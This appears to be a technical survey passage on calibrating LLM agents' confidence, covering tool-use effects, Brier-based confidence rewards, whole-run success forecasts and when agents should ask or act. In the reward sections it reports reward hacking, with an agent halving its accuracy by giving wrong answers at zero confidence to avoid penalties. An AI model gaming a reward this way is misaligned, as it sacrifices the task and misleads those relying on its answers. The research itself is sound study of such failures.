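Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, tested how tools affect verbalized confidence. They compared three versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model with 3 billion parameters. One had no tools, one had a tool and instructions for using it, and one had also learned to use the tool through reinforcement learning. For factual questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA the tool was a search engine, and for math problems it was a Python interpreter. They then averaged the model's stated confidence over the questions that all three versions got wrong:

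| Test | Tool | No tool | Prompted to use tool | Trained to use tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| HotpotQA | Search | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| AIME 2024 | Code | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| AIME 2025 | Code | 0.968 | 0.904 | 0.879 |
| MATH-500 | Code | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

Confidence in wrong answers rose with search and fell with code, and the differences between the first and last versions were statistically significant. Xuan and colleagues attribute this to the feedback each tool gives. A faulty program often crashes or returns an error message, so the agent can tell that something is wrong. A search nearly always returns something, whether or not it answers the question. They suggest that the agent then treats the search itself as due diligence and mistakes passages that share words with the question for evidence.

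This explanation is plausible, and it fits the earlier finding that agents rely heavily on paragraphs from the wrong pages. But the experiment can't separate the effect of the tool from the effect of the task, because the model used search only to find facts and code only to do math. Its confidence on the math problems also started at about 0.97, so it had little room to rise.

Training may have caused part of the change in the search agents. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani et al., 2025) reports that rewarding only correct answers often worsens calibration, because a wrong guess is penalized no more than admitting ignorance. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (Wang, Lou et al., 2026) found that GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, often causes overconfidence. But confidence rose even in the search agents without such training, and it fell in the trained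 code agents, so training can't be the whole explanation.

The model's small size is another concern. When it was prompted to use Python, its accuracy fell from 63.4% to 48.6% on MATH-500 and by nearly two-thirds on both sets of problems from AIME, a hard high-school competition. A model that writes worse programs probably gets more error messages, so a stronger model might get fewer and lose less of its confidence. Xuan and colleagues say they don't know how the effect changes with scale.

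#### Confidence in wrong answers is not calibration

The averages above don't measure calibration, because they leave out the questions the model got right. On Natural Questions, search and training raised accuracy from 15.5% to 43.1%. If the model without search was about as confident in its right answers as in its wrong ones, its confidence exceeded its accuracy by about 0.72. The trained search agent had an expected calibration error of 0.53, so by the usual definition calibration probably improved, even though the agent was more confident when it was wrong. On HotpotQA, where accuracy rose only from 18.7% to 27.4%, the same comparison gives 0.67 without search and 0.70 for the trained agent, so calibration changed little.

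The trained code agent had a calibration error of 0.15 on MATH-500 but 0.69 on AIME 2024, as high as the search agent's on HotpotQA. An interpreter can report that a program crashed, but not that it solved the wrong problem. On hard problems, the agent was still almost 90% confident in its wrong answers.

Larger search agents seem to have similar problems. Xuan and colleagues note that agents with search had higher calibration errors than models alone on both BrowseComp, a 2025 test of finding obscure facts online, and its Chinese counterpart. In their own tests on SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 factual questions, search agents trained only for correct answers had calibration errors of 0.61 (Qwen2.5-3B), 0.44 (Qwen2.5-7B) and 0.29 (the newer Qwen3-4B).

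### Rewarding honest confidence

Damani and colleagues proposed rewarding a model for its stated confidence as well as its answer. Let $Y$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $q$ be the stated confidence. The reward subtracts the squared error that the Brier score measures:

$$R = Y - (q - Y)^2$$

If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2$$

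The expected reward is highest at $q = p$, so the model does best by stating its true probability of being right. That maximum is $p^2$, which increases with $p$, so in theory the model should also try to be right.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains why the penalty has to be bounded. A logarithmic penalty also favors the true probability, but it can become arbitrarily large. On a question that the model has a 50% chance of getting right, it would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average by answering with honest confidence, but 0 by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. The model would do better to answer wrongly on purpose whenever its chance of being right was below about 65%. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) warns more generally that a poorly designed confidence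 reward can encourage wrong answers.

The Brier-based reward has a milder version of this problem. With zero confidence, a correct answer earns 1 − 1 = 0, the same as a wrong one, so a model that has learned to always give 0% confidence gains nothing by getting an answer right. Even a model whose stated confidence always matches its true chance of being correct gains little reward from improving on hard questions. Raising that chance from 0 to 10% adds only 0.01 to the expected reward, while raising it from 80% to 90% adds 0.17.

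#### Separating right answers from wrong ones

Xuan and colleagues tested two remedies. The simpler one multiplies the Brier penalty by 1/3, so that a correct answer always earns at least 2/3 and a wrong one never earns more than 0. The other is a new formula, the margin-separated calibration reward, which gives right and wrong answers separate weights:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + \beta_1\left(1 - (1-q)^2\right) & \text{if the answer is right} \\ -\beta_2\, q^2 & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

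A correct answer now earns at least 1 and a wrong one at most 0. However, this margin doesn't ensure that the stated confidence is honest. The expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p\left[1 + \beta_1\left(1-(1-q)^2\right)\right] - (1-p)\,\beta_2\, q^2$$

Its derivative with respect to $q$ is $2p\beta_1(1-q) - 2(1-p)\beta_2 q$. Setting this to zero gives

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{\beta_1}{\beta_2}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}$$

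To maximize its expected reward, a model should state a confidence whose odds are the true odds multiplied by $\beta_1/\beta_2$, which matches the true probability only if the weights are equal. A model with a 50% chance of being right should state 67% if $\beta_1$ is twice $\beta_2$, and 33% if $\beta_2$ is twice $\beta_1$. Xuan and colleagues define the reward for any two positive weights, so their definition includes versions that train a model to overstate or understate its confidence.

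With equal weights, the new formula is more similar to the simpler remedy than it looks. If both weights are $\beta$, it equals the Brier-based reward with a penalty weight of $\beta/(1+\beta)$, multiplied by $1+\beta$. A penalty weight of 1/3 corresponds to $\beta = 1/2$. Training used GRPO, which rescales rewards among attempts at the same question, so the constant factor should make little difference.

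### What training achieved

Xuan and colleagues trained three search agents on Natural Questions and HotpotQA with each reward. These are the results for the smallest, Qwen2.5-3B:

| Reward | Natural Questions: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | SimpleQA Verified: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 43.1% | 0.528 | 0.600 | 34.8% | 0.610 | 0.702 |
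| Brier-based, full penalty | 22.3% | 0.091 | 0.941 | 21.2% | 0.027 | 0.983 |
| Brier-based, one-third penalty | 44.5% | 0.307 | 0.677 | 35.8% | 0.203 | 0.740 |
| Margin-separated | 45.5% | 0.303 | 0.699 | 36.6% | 0.192 | 0.763 |

The full penalty produced excellent confidence scores but halved accuracy on Natural Questions, which the researchers describe as reward hacking. The agent could get a reward of zero instead of a penalty by giving a wrong answer with no confidence, and the results suggest that it often did. Qwen2.5-7B, which started out more accurate, gained accuracy on Natural Questions under the same reward but lost it on the other two tests.

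For all three models, the margin-separated reward reduced calibration error and kept accuracy close to or above the original level. In most comparisons, it did only slightly better than the one-third penalty, as expected from the algebra if the weights were equal. The agents also stayed accurate when they used a live web search service instead of a stored copy of Wikipedia, and they were still better calibrated than agents trained only for correct answers.

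The rise in AUROC from 0.600 to 0.699 shows that the agent became somewhat better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, because rescaling the scores without changing their order cannot raise AUROC. The drop in calibration error is weaker evidence, since recalibration could have achieved it without retraining. The comparison with recalibration was weak because it softened every score by the same fixed amount, and it lowered the error on Natural Questions only from 0.528 to 0.500.

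The agent may not have learned to give intermediate probabilities, though. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the calibration error and the Brier score are almost identical under all three confidence rewards (0.303 for both on Natural Questions with the margin-separated reward). The two measures coincide when nearly every stated confidence is 0 or 100%. An agent that gives only those two values can't be used with a threshold such as the 0.90 in the tiger problem.

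With a code interpreter, the margin-separated reward reduced the 3-billion-parameter agent's calibration error from 0.151 to 0.057 on MATH-500, but only from 0.692 to 0.573 on the harder AIME 2024 problems. On AIME 2024, the agent's confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones barely better than chance, even after the AUROC rose from 0.489 to 0.548.

Other researchers avoid the conflict between accuracy and calibration by changing what they reward. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) rewards a model for being more confident in partial solutions that are more likely to lead to a right answer, without setting a target value for that confidence. In tests on AIME 2024 with a 7-billion-parameter model and no tools, the researchers varied the weight of this reward tenfold. Accuracy stayed between 48.2% and 50.0%, and calibration error between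 0.061 and 0.077. When they varied the weight of a Brier-based reward instead, accuracy fell as calibration improved.

*Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) recommends leaving the agent's behavior unchanged and training only a separate component that estimates confidence. If the score for those estimates also shapes what the agent does, the agent can improve it by steering toward situations that are easier to predict. A separate estimator avoids this problem because it doesn't affect the agent's actions, but it also can't make the agent more accurate.

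## Confidence in a whole run

The operator of an airline's agent mostly wants to know whether the whole run will leave the right booking in the database. A run can include a dozen tool calls and messages. Combining the scores of these steps does not, in general, give a reliable score for the run, even when every step's score is perfectly calibrated.

### Why step scores do not multiply

Lin and colleagues prove this with a coin toss. An agent has to take two steps, each of which succeeds half the time. It states 50% confidence before each step, so it is calibrated at both. The run succeeds only if both steps succeed, and multiplying the two confidences gives 1/4.

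Now suppose that a single coin toss decides both steps. If both succeed on heads, the run succeeds half the time. If the first succeeds on heads and the second on tails, the run never succeeds. The step confidences are the same in both cases, so no formula that uses only those numbers can give the right probability for both.

For two steps with success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the true rate for the run is

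$$\Pr(\text{both succeed}) = p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two outcomes. The product $p_1p_2$ is right only if $\rho$ is zero. With two steps that each succeed 90% of the time, this hardly matters, because the product is 81% and the true rate must be between 80% and 90%. With ten such steps, the product is 35% and the true rate could be anywhere from 0 to 90%.

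Step probabilities can be multiplied if each one takes the earlier steps into account. Let $q_t$ be the probability that step $t$ succeeds given that every earlier step did. The probability that all $T$ steps succeed is exactly $q_1 q_2 \cdots q_T$, even if failures at different steps are correlated. But $q_t$ is hard to estimate late in a run, because only runs with no earlier failures provide evidence. If each step has a 5% chance of failing, about 80 runs in 1,000 reach step 50 without a failure.

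Lin and colleagues measured this problem in the household game ALFWorld. They ran an agent based on Qwen3.5-9B 512 times on 134 games, with a limit of 50 steps. A step counted as correct if it did not lengthen the remaining plan of the game's built-in expert planner. Multiplying the average success rates of the first 20 steps gave 0.490, but the actual rate of error-free runs was 0.622. Over 50 steps, the figures were 0.139 and 0.274. The product was too low because errors clustered in the same runs. Some of that clustering occurred because hard games cause errors at many steps, but a small positive correlation between errors remained among repeated runs of the same game.

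Overconfidence has the opposite effect, making the product too high. If an agent states 95% confidence at each of four steps but is right 85% of the time, the product is 0.81, while the true rate would be 0.52 if errors were independent. In another test by Lin and colleagues, the agent answered chains of four unrelated questions, and calibration error rose from between 0.16 and 0.20 for single answers to between 0.36 and 0.53 for the product. On the one set of chains where errors were measurably correlated, overconfidence contributed about ten times as much to the miscalibration as the correlation did.

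### When the agent can repair a failed step

Agents often get a second chance at a failed step, but all of the above assumes that one failure ruins the run. Suppose a search works 80% of the time, and the agent notices any failure and retries once with the same odds. The search then succeeds 96% of the time, and a run with two such searches succeeds 92% of the time. Multiplying the first-attempt success rates would give 64%.

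Lin and colleagues consider a definition that allows for repair, in which a step succeeds if the run can still succeed afterward. Booking the wrong fare would count as a success only if the fare is refundable. The run then succeeds exactly when every step does. But an agent usually can't observe whether success is still possible, and estimating that is the original problem of scoring the run.

An agent's chance of repairing a mistake depends heavily on feedback from its environment. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) found that software agents often fail to notice their own mistakes but recover because the feedback they get is rich. Agents that operate a computer through its screen notice their errors more often but, without such feedback, stay stuck.

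An agent may also undo a mistake too late to complete the task. Lin and colleagues found that after a first error in ALFWorld, agents got back to their earlier distance from the goal in about 60% of runs, but completed the task in only 10% with Qwen3.5-9B and 8% with the weaker Llama-3.1-8B. They attribute the low completion rates to the steps spent undoing the damage. Hard games probably contribute too, since they cause both early errors and failures. The agents' stated confidence gave little warning, averaging at least 0.84 for the action that turned out to be the first error.

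### Adding up uncertainty over a run

Oh and colleagues measure a run's uncertainty as a sum instead of a product of confidences. Let $A_i$ be the agent's action at turn $i$, $O_i$ the observation that follows, and $E_i$ the state of the environment, which here includes the transcript and the database. $E_0$ is the task and $O_0$ the user's first request. The total uncertainty over $T$ turns is

$$U(\text{run}) = U(E_0, O_0) + \sum_{i=1}^{T}\Big[\,U(A_i \mid E_{i-1}, O_{i-1}) + U(O_i \mid A_i, E_i)\Big]$$

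If $U$ is entropy, this follows exactly from the rules of probability, without assuming that the turns are independent. For the airline agent, the first term measures uncertainty about what the customer might ask for. The action terms measure uncertainty about what the agent might do next, and the observation terms measure uncertainty about what the customer might say or the database might return. Many earlier methods are special cases that keep only some of these terms. For example, a confidence score for a single answer usually includes only the term for the first action.

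High uncertainty in this sense doesn't always mean a high risk of failure. If the agent is equally likely to check seats or fare rules first, it has one bit of uncertainty about its action, but either choice may be fine. Also, every term is at least zero, so another turn can never lower the total, even if the agent uses it to ask a question that settles what the customer wants. Oh and colleagues recognize both problems. They argue that a useful measure should reflect the information an agent gains by asking questions and looking things up, which existing methods mostly ignore.

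They tried three existing scores on τ²-bench with two models. For each run, they averaged the uncertainty of the agent's own actions. These are the AUROCs for predicting whether the run would succeed:

| Model and domain | Tasks completed | Token log-probability | Token entropy | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, retail | 51% | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4.1, telecom | 52% | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
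| Kimi-K2.5, retail | 45% | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Kimi-K2.5, telecom | 97% | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

Many of these scores are close to chance. Only GPT-4.1's scores in telecom had a statistically significant correlation with success. The last row is based on about four failures in 114 tasks, so it is very weak evidence. In telecom, average uncertainty fell more sharply toward the end of failed runs than of successful ones, so an operator who took falling uncertainty as a good sign would have been misled.

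The test evaluates only part of the formula, leaving out the first request and all the observations, for which the agent's own probabilities are unreliable.

### Combining the signals from each step

*Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) compares three ways to turn step scores into a run score: taking the average, the last score or the lowest score. A run with step confidences of 0.95, 0.95, 0.40 and 0.95 scores 0.81 by the average, 0.95 by the last step and 0.40 by the lowest. The last score is the most sensible of the three if the agent repaired whatever went wrong at the third step, and the lowest is the most sensible if it didn't, but the scores alone aren't enough to tell whether it did.

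An early method tried to work this out from the text. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *SAUP*, gave each step a weight $W_i$ as well as an uncertainty $U_i$, and combined them over $N$ steps by

$$U_{\text{SAUP}} = \sqrt{\frac{W_1^2U_1^2 + W_2^2U_2^2 + \cdots + W_N^2U_N^2}{N}}$$

Squaring makes a single highly uncertain step count for more. Four steps with uncertainties of 0.05, 0.05, 0.60 and 0.05 have an ordinary average of 0.19, but this formula gives 0.30 if all the weights are 1, and 0.60 if the third step has a weight of 2.

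The weights depend on how far off track the agent seems to be. A small language model measures how well the run so far matches the question, and how well each observation matches the action that produced it. A hidden Markov model uses these two measures to infer whether the agent is on track, moderately off track or far off track. In tests with ReAct agents on question answering, Zhao and colleagues report AUROC improvements of up to 20% over earlier methods. The resulting score ranks runs, and an operator would still have to calibrate it to get a probability.

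#### Learning the combination from past runs

With enough labeled runs, a program can learn how to combine the signals. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) does this with a method called Holistic Trajectory Calibration, which reduces the token probabilities of a run to 48 numbers. These describe how confidence changes between steps, how much it varies within a step, what it was at the first and last steps, and how long the run was. A logistic regression then turns the numbers into a probability of success. The paper uses such a simple model because labeled runs are expensive, and it was more accurate and more stable than neural networks trained on 100 to 400 examples.

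Here is the version that selects a subset of the 48 features, compared with the agent's stated confidence:

| Test | Stated confidence: calibration error | AUROC | Trained calibrator: calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 0.121 | 0.655 | 0.068 | 0.752 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.454 | 0.593 | 0.102 | 0.706 |
| HLE (very hard expert questions) | 0.656 | 0.614 | 0.031 | 0.644 |

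On HLE, the calibration error almost disappeared, but the ranking hardly improved. The calibrator mostly learned that the agent rarely succeeds on such questions, which is useful but doesn't help much in finding the few right answers.

A transfer experiment shows the same distinction more clearly. A calibrator trained on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, ranked runs on HLE as well as one trained on HLE (AUROC 0.645 against 0.644), but its calibration error was 0.504 instead of 0.031. The same warning signs applied on HLE, but they corresponded to a different success rate. Transfer worked much better between similar tasks, such as from SimpleQA to HotpotQA. On GAIA, a test of general assistants, a calibrator trained on seven datasets together, not including GAIA, had a lower calibration error than one trained on GAIA (0.118 against 0.142), although its AUROC was also lower (0.647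 against 0.686).

The model's activations seem to contain more information about success than its token probabilities. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) compared the two in nine combinations of model and environment, and a method based on activations had the best AUROC and Brier score in all nine. Zhang and colleagues' method did much better than a single average of the token probabilities in most of them.

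### Single-answer methods on multi-turn tasks

*Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) tested whether the usual confidence scores for single answers still work on whole runs. It used five models, from Qwen2.5-7B to MiniMax-M3, on four sets of multi-turn tasks, one from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard and three from τ²-bench.

To measure agreement between samples, they ran every task three more times and compared those runs with the original. One simple measure compares only the kinds of action in each run. Suppose one run reads the reservation, searches for flights and changes the booking, while another reads the reservation, searches for flights and transfers the customer to a person. The two runs share two of four distinct actions, so their agreement is 0.5. For another measure, a second language model judges whether two runs reached the same outcome, but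 not whether that outcome was right.

This table shows the average AUROC for each type of score, using its best variant for each model and dataset:

| Score | Average AUROC | Highest AUROC | Extra cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.628 | 0.725 | None |
| The model judges its own run | 0.691 | 0.885 | One model call |
| Agreement on actions | 0.705 | 0.849 | Three more runs |
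| Agreement on the final message | 0.603 | 0.832 | Three more runs and local text comparisons |
| Agreement on the outcome, judged by a model | 0.686 | 0.868 | Three more runs and three model calls |

Choosing the best variant after seeing the results favors the types with many variants, yet token probabilities, which had the most, still came second to last. Higher token probabilities could indicate success or failure, depending on how the steps were combined. For Qwen3.5-9B in telecom, the product of token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.73 when averaged over turns, but 0.23 when taken from the first turn alone. Of 240 results for token probabilities, 91 were below 0.5. An operator can't know in advance which combination will work, and the wrong one would send the good runs for review.

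Bouchard and Chauhan also adapted SAUP's weights to these tasks. On τ²-bench, their best version averaged 0.434, worse than the 0.53 from simply multiplying the token probabilities at the last turn. The original SAUP relies on written thoughts and on training labels that these runs lack, so this isn't a fair reproduction. The result still suggests that SAUP's success in question answering doesn't carry over easily to customer service.

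Agreement between runs can also be misleading when an agent usually fails, because runs that fail in the same way agree with each other. GPT-4o-mini completed only 11% of the telecom tasks, so most comparisons were between two failed runs. The judged agreement between outcomes on these tasks had an AUROC of 0.342, which is worse than chance.

Of the methods that needed little compute, asking the model to judge its own run worked best, but it was also unreliable. Qwen3.5-9B and MiniMax-M3 each completed 74% of the airline tasks. When they judged whether their own runs had succeeded, the probability they gave to "True" had an AUROC of 0.36 for Qwen and 0.66 for MiniMax. Both AUROCs are imprecise because each model had only 50 airline tasks and 13 failures.

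Running an agent three more times for a real customer could create three extra bookings. Bouchard and Chauhan tried a safer version on the airline tasks, keeping GPT-4o-mini's transcript fixed and resampling only the next action. Its AUROC was at most 0.588, so much of the useful disagreement seems to appear only when the runs can diverge.

### Measuring forecasts during the run

A score computed after the run ends comes too late to prevent a bad booking. Lin and colleagues therefore ask the agent at every step for the probability that the whole run will succeed, and compare each forecast with the final outcome. This method needs no labels for individual steps, which is useful because Oh and colleagues found that only 4 of 44 agent benchmarks evaluate every turn.

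Their measure is the trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error, or TC-ECE. It applies the usual binned calibration error to the forecasts, or checkpoints, from all runs:

$$\text{TC-ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|\,\bar{Y}_m - \bar{R}_m\big|$$

where $n_m$ of the $n$ checkpoints fall in bin $m$, $\bar{R}_m$ is their average forecast and $\bar{Y}_m$ is the share that belong to successful runs.

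Pooling the checkpoints can hide large errors. For example, suppose an agent always forecasts 60%, and 70 of its 100 runs succeed. By step 5, 40 runs are still going, and 14 of those will succeed. Checking at steps 1 and 5 gives 140 checkpoints, 84 of them from successful runs. That is 60%, the same as the forecast, so the TC-ECE is zero. But the forecast was 10 points too low at step 1 and 25 points too high at step 5. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting the signed gap at each step, which is the average forecast minus the success rate of the runs that reached that step.

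This pattern appears in real runs. Qwen2.5-32B answered 300 HotpotQA questions with a ReAct agent, and its TC-ECE was 0.125. Its forecasts were 17 points too low at the first step and 32 points too high at the sixth. Recalibrating all the forecasts together cut the TC-ECE to 0.028 but left the late errors almost unchanged. In ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B's forecasts went from 12 points too low in the first ten steps to 42 points too high in the last ten. Its confidence in individual steps was too low throughout, even late in the runs, when its confidence in the whole run was too high.

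#### The step number as a baseline

To test whether stated confidence merely tracks the length of a run, Lin and colleagues compared it with a forecast based only on the current step number:

| Task and model | Stated confidence: TC-ECE | AUROC | Step number: TC-ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.125 | 0.591 | 0.046 | 0.562 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.209 | 0.533 | 0.021 | 0.755 |
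| ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.650 | 0.293 | 0.009 | 0.768 |

On HotpotQA, none of the differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In ALFWorld, the step number did clearly better on both measures. Llama's stated confidence was worse than chance because it rose as runs went on, while the runs still going became less likely to succeed.

Lin and colleagues got a third result when they ran a newer model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, on the same HotpotQA questions on 28 August 2026. It answered 72% correctly, compared with 66% for Qwen2.5-32B, but its TC-ECE was twice as high, at 0.248, and it was overconfident at every step. Its runs were so short and uniform that the step number ranked checkpoints no better than chance (AUROC 0.495), and stated confidence ranked them significantly better. Across these tests, stated confidence did not consistently beat a step counter.

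The calibration comparison somewhat favors the step-number forecast, because the researchers fitted it to labeled runs. When they recalibrated Qwen3.5-9B's stated confidence in the same way, its calibration error in ALFWorld fell to 0.008, but its AUROC stayed at about 0.55. The step-number forecast is the same for every run at step 12, so an operator can't use it to choose which of those runs to look at.

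The outcome of a run may be especially hard to forecast early when the agent explores. *Last Step Matters* (2026) studied deep-research agents, which search the web at length before writing an answer and often abandon one line of search for another. Uncertainty early in their runs did not predict failure.

#### Training an agent to forecast its outcome

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to better forecast its own success. At each step, the agent states its confidence $c$ that the whole run will succeed. Its reward is $1-(c-Y)^2$, where $Y$ is 1 if the run succeeds and 0 if it fails. This is the same kind of Brier score used to train confidence in single answers, applied to the final outcome.

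A forecast can rank runs well because it recognizes easy tasks, because it detects that an attempt is going well, or because it tracks the step number. To estimate how much the last of these contributed, Hathidara built a predictor from the step number and the length of the agent's output, and also removed their effect from the trained agent's confidence. These are the AUROCs on recorded runs:

| Environment | Before training | After training | Step number and output length only | After training, with those effects removed |
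|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.517 | 0.681 | 0.787 | 0.626 |
| TextWorld | 0.578 | 0.722 | 0.855 | 0.677 |
| WebShop | 0.462 | 0.850 | 0.799 | 0.811 |

The simple predictor beat the trained agent in two of the three environments. But the agent had learned something beyond run length, since the values in the last column are well above chance in all three.

Training on live runs in ALFWorld lowered the expected calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12 without reducing the success rate. In the first three steps, the AUROC rose by 0.05 to 0.10, depending on the reward. Most of the gain came from the agent recognizing at the start which tasks it would fail. It was much worse at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Such a forecast could help an airline decide which requests to give to a person, but would be less useful for noticing that an ordinary request had gone wrong.

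### Coding agents' forecasts of their own success

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested stronger models on harder work, using 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. In each task, an agent has to fix or extend real software, and a typical solution changes about 100 lines in four files. A second agent, built on the same model, estimated the first agent's chance of success at three points. Before the work, it could read the request and the code but not run anything. During the work, it saw the transcript so far. Afterward, it reviewed the finished change.

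| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average predicted success, review after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| AUROC, forecast before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC, review after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC, review that looks for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

All three were badly overconfident. Gemini's forecasts before starting work averaged 99%, so they could hardly vary from one task to another. These models are about a year old, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's overconfidence on HotpotQA suggests that the problem persists in newer models.

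For every model, the forecast made before the work ranked outcomes slightly better than the review afterward, although the reviewer had more information. None of the differences was statistically significant. For GPT, the 95% intervals were 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and 0.46 to 0.70 after it. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution distracts the reviewer from what makes the task hard. One agent had to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. The forecaster gave it a 45% chance of success because the work depended on an exact internal name that was hard to find without outside documentation. The reviewer saw a tidy change with sound-looking logic and raised the estimate to 82%, but the change failed.

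In Kaddour and colleagues' experiments, Claude's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through a run to 17% at three quarters, which was below its true success rate. The drop did not help predict failure, because estimates fell at least as much in successful runs as in failed ones. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, overconfidence instead grew toward the end. The results may differ because Kaddour and colleagues had a separate agent look for signs of confusion, while Lin and colleagues asked the working agent about its own chances.

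#### Asking for bugs

Instructing the reviewer to look for bugs before giving an estimate reduced overconfidence. Expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude, while the cost per review rose from $0.23 to $0.52. In one task, an agent had to make a library catalog return a new identifier. The standard reviewer approved a one-line change with 85% confidence. The bug-hunting reviewer correctly found that a later function would still leave the identifier out, and gave the change 25%.

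A lower estimate can come from finding a real flaw or from general pessimism. To tell which, Kaddour and colleagues compared how far the estimates fell for working and failed solutions. For GPT, they fell by 11 points for working solutions and 12 for failed ones, so the instruction lowered the estimates without making them much better at separating the two groups. Rescaling the standard review's estimates with a simple formula fitted to past outcomes gave better calibration, with an error of 0.01. But the AUROC was only 0.58, so most of the rescaled estimates must be close to the overall success rate of 35%.

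For the other two models, the estimates fell more when the solution was wrong. Gemini's fell by 18 points when it was wrong and 5 when it was right, and Claude's fell by 16 and 8. A better reviewer would produce this pattern, but with 100 tasks neither difference was statistically significant.

Asking three models for a forecast did not solve the problem either. Before the work began, all three predicted the same outcome for 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. When told to look for bugs, they agreed on 44% of the tasks and were right on 38% of those.

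## Deciding when to check, ask or stop

Even with a perfect forecast of failure, an agent would still have to decide what to do next. An airline agent that is 90% sure which booking a customer wants canceled could go ahead, ask the customer, hand the case to a person or give up. The best choice depends on how much harm a mistake would do, how much trouble asking would cause, and whether the answer could change what the agent does.

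### The value of information

The value of information is the expected gain from learning something before acting. If $b$ is the agent's belief, $U$ the payoff, $a$ an action and $o$ a possible answer, then

$$\text{VOI} = \mathbb{E}_{o}\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[U \mid a, b, o]\Big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[U \mid a, b]$$

In the first term the agent chooses after hearing the answer, and in the second it chooses now. The agent should ask if the difference between the two outweighs the downside of asking.

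Suppose that canceling the right booking is worth 10, canceling the wrong one is worth −100, and asking the customer is worth −1 but always identifies the right booking. For an agent that is 90% certain, acting is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, while asking first is worth 10 − 1 = 9. If the agent couldn't ask, its best option would be to do nothing, which is worth 0, so the value of information is 10 before subtracting the 1 for asking.

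Now suppose the airline can restore a wrongly canceled booking for 5. At 90% certainty, acting is then worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5 = 8.5, and asking is still slightly better. At 95% certainty, acting is worth 9.25 and is better than asking. If the agent can also cancel the right booking after a mistake, the outcome is still worth 10 − 5 = 5 when it makes one, and acting is better at 90% too.

In general, if success gains $G$, a mistake loses $L$ and a question costs $c$, acting beats asking when the agent's certainty is above $1 - c/(G+L)$:

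| Result of a mistake | Acting at 90% | Asking | Certainty needed to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loses 100 | −1 | 9 | 99.1% |
| Loses 5 | 8.5 | 9 | 93.3% |
| Costs 5 to fix, and the task still succeeds | 9.5 | 9 | 80.0% |

No single confidence threshold works for all three rows. An agent that asked whenever it was less than 95% sure would act at 96% in the first row, although acting is worth 5.6 and asking is worth 9. In the last row, it would ask at 85%, although acting is worth more, at 9.25.

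A check has no value if no result could change the action. In the tiger problem, an agent might have heard three more growls from behind one door than the other. Listening again would lower its score by one point and change the difference to two or four, but the agent would open the same door in either case.

Fixed thresholds come from problems with fixed penalties. Lin and colleagues trace these thresholds to Chow's rule (1970), under which a classifier declines to answer if its best answer has a probability below $1-\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the penalty for declining and the penalty for an error is 1. The threshold depends only on these penalties, which for an agent can change from one tool call to the next.

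### Searching when unsure

*Towards Uncertainty-Aware Language Agent* (Han, Buntine and Shareghi, 2024) describes UALA, an early agent that uses an uncertainty threshold to decide when to search. UALA first answers without tools. If its uncertainty is above the threshold, it starts a ReAct loop with a search tool. If it is still too uncertain afterward, it asks a person.

The method sets the threshold using the model's correct answers to 500 training questions. In the main version, 90% of those answers fell below the threshold, so about one correct answer in ten would trigger a needless search. The threshold doesn't depend on how many wrong answers it catches, whether a search would fix them, or the resources a search uses.

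These are the results with GPT-3.5, as the percentage of correct answers with the total number of tool calls in parentheses:

| Method | HotpotQA (500 questions) | StrategyQA (229 yes-no questions) |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, no tools | 34.8 (0) | 57.6 (0) |
| Majority vote, no tools | 39.4 (0) | 58.5 (0) |
| ReAct on every question | 32.0 (2,114) | 55.5 (709) |
| UALA, token probabilities | 38.2 (403) | 65.5 (134) |
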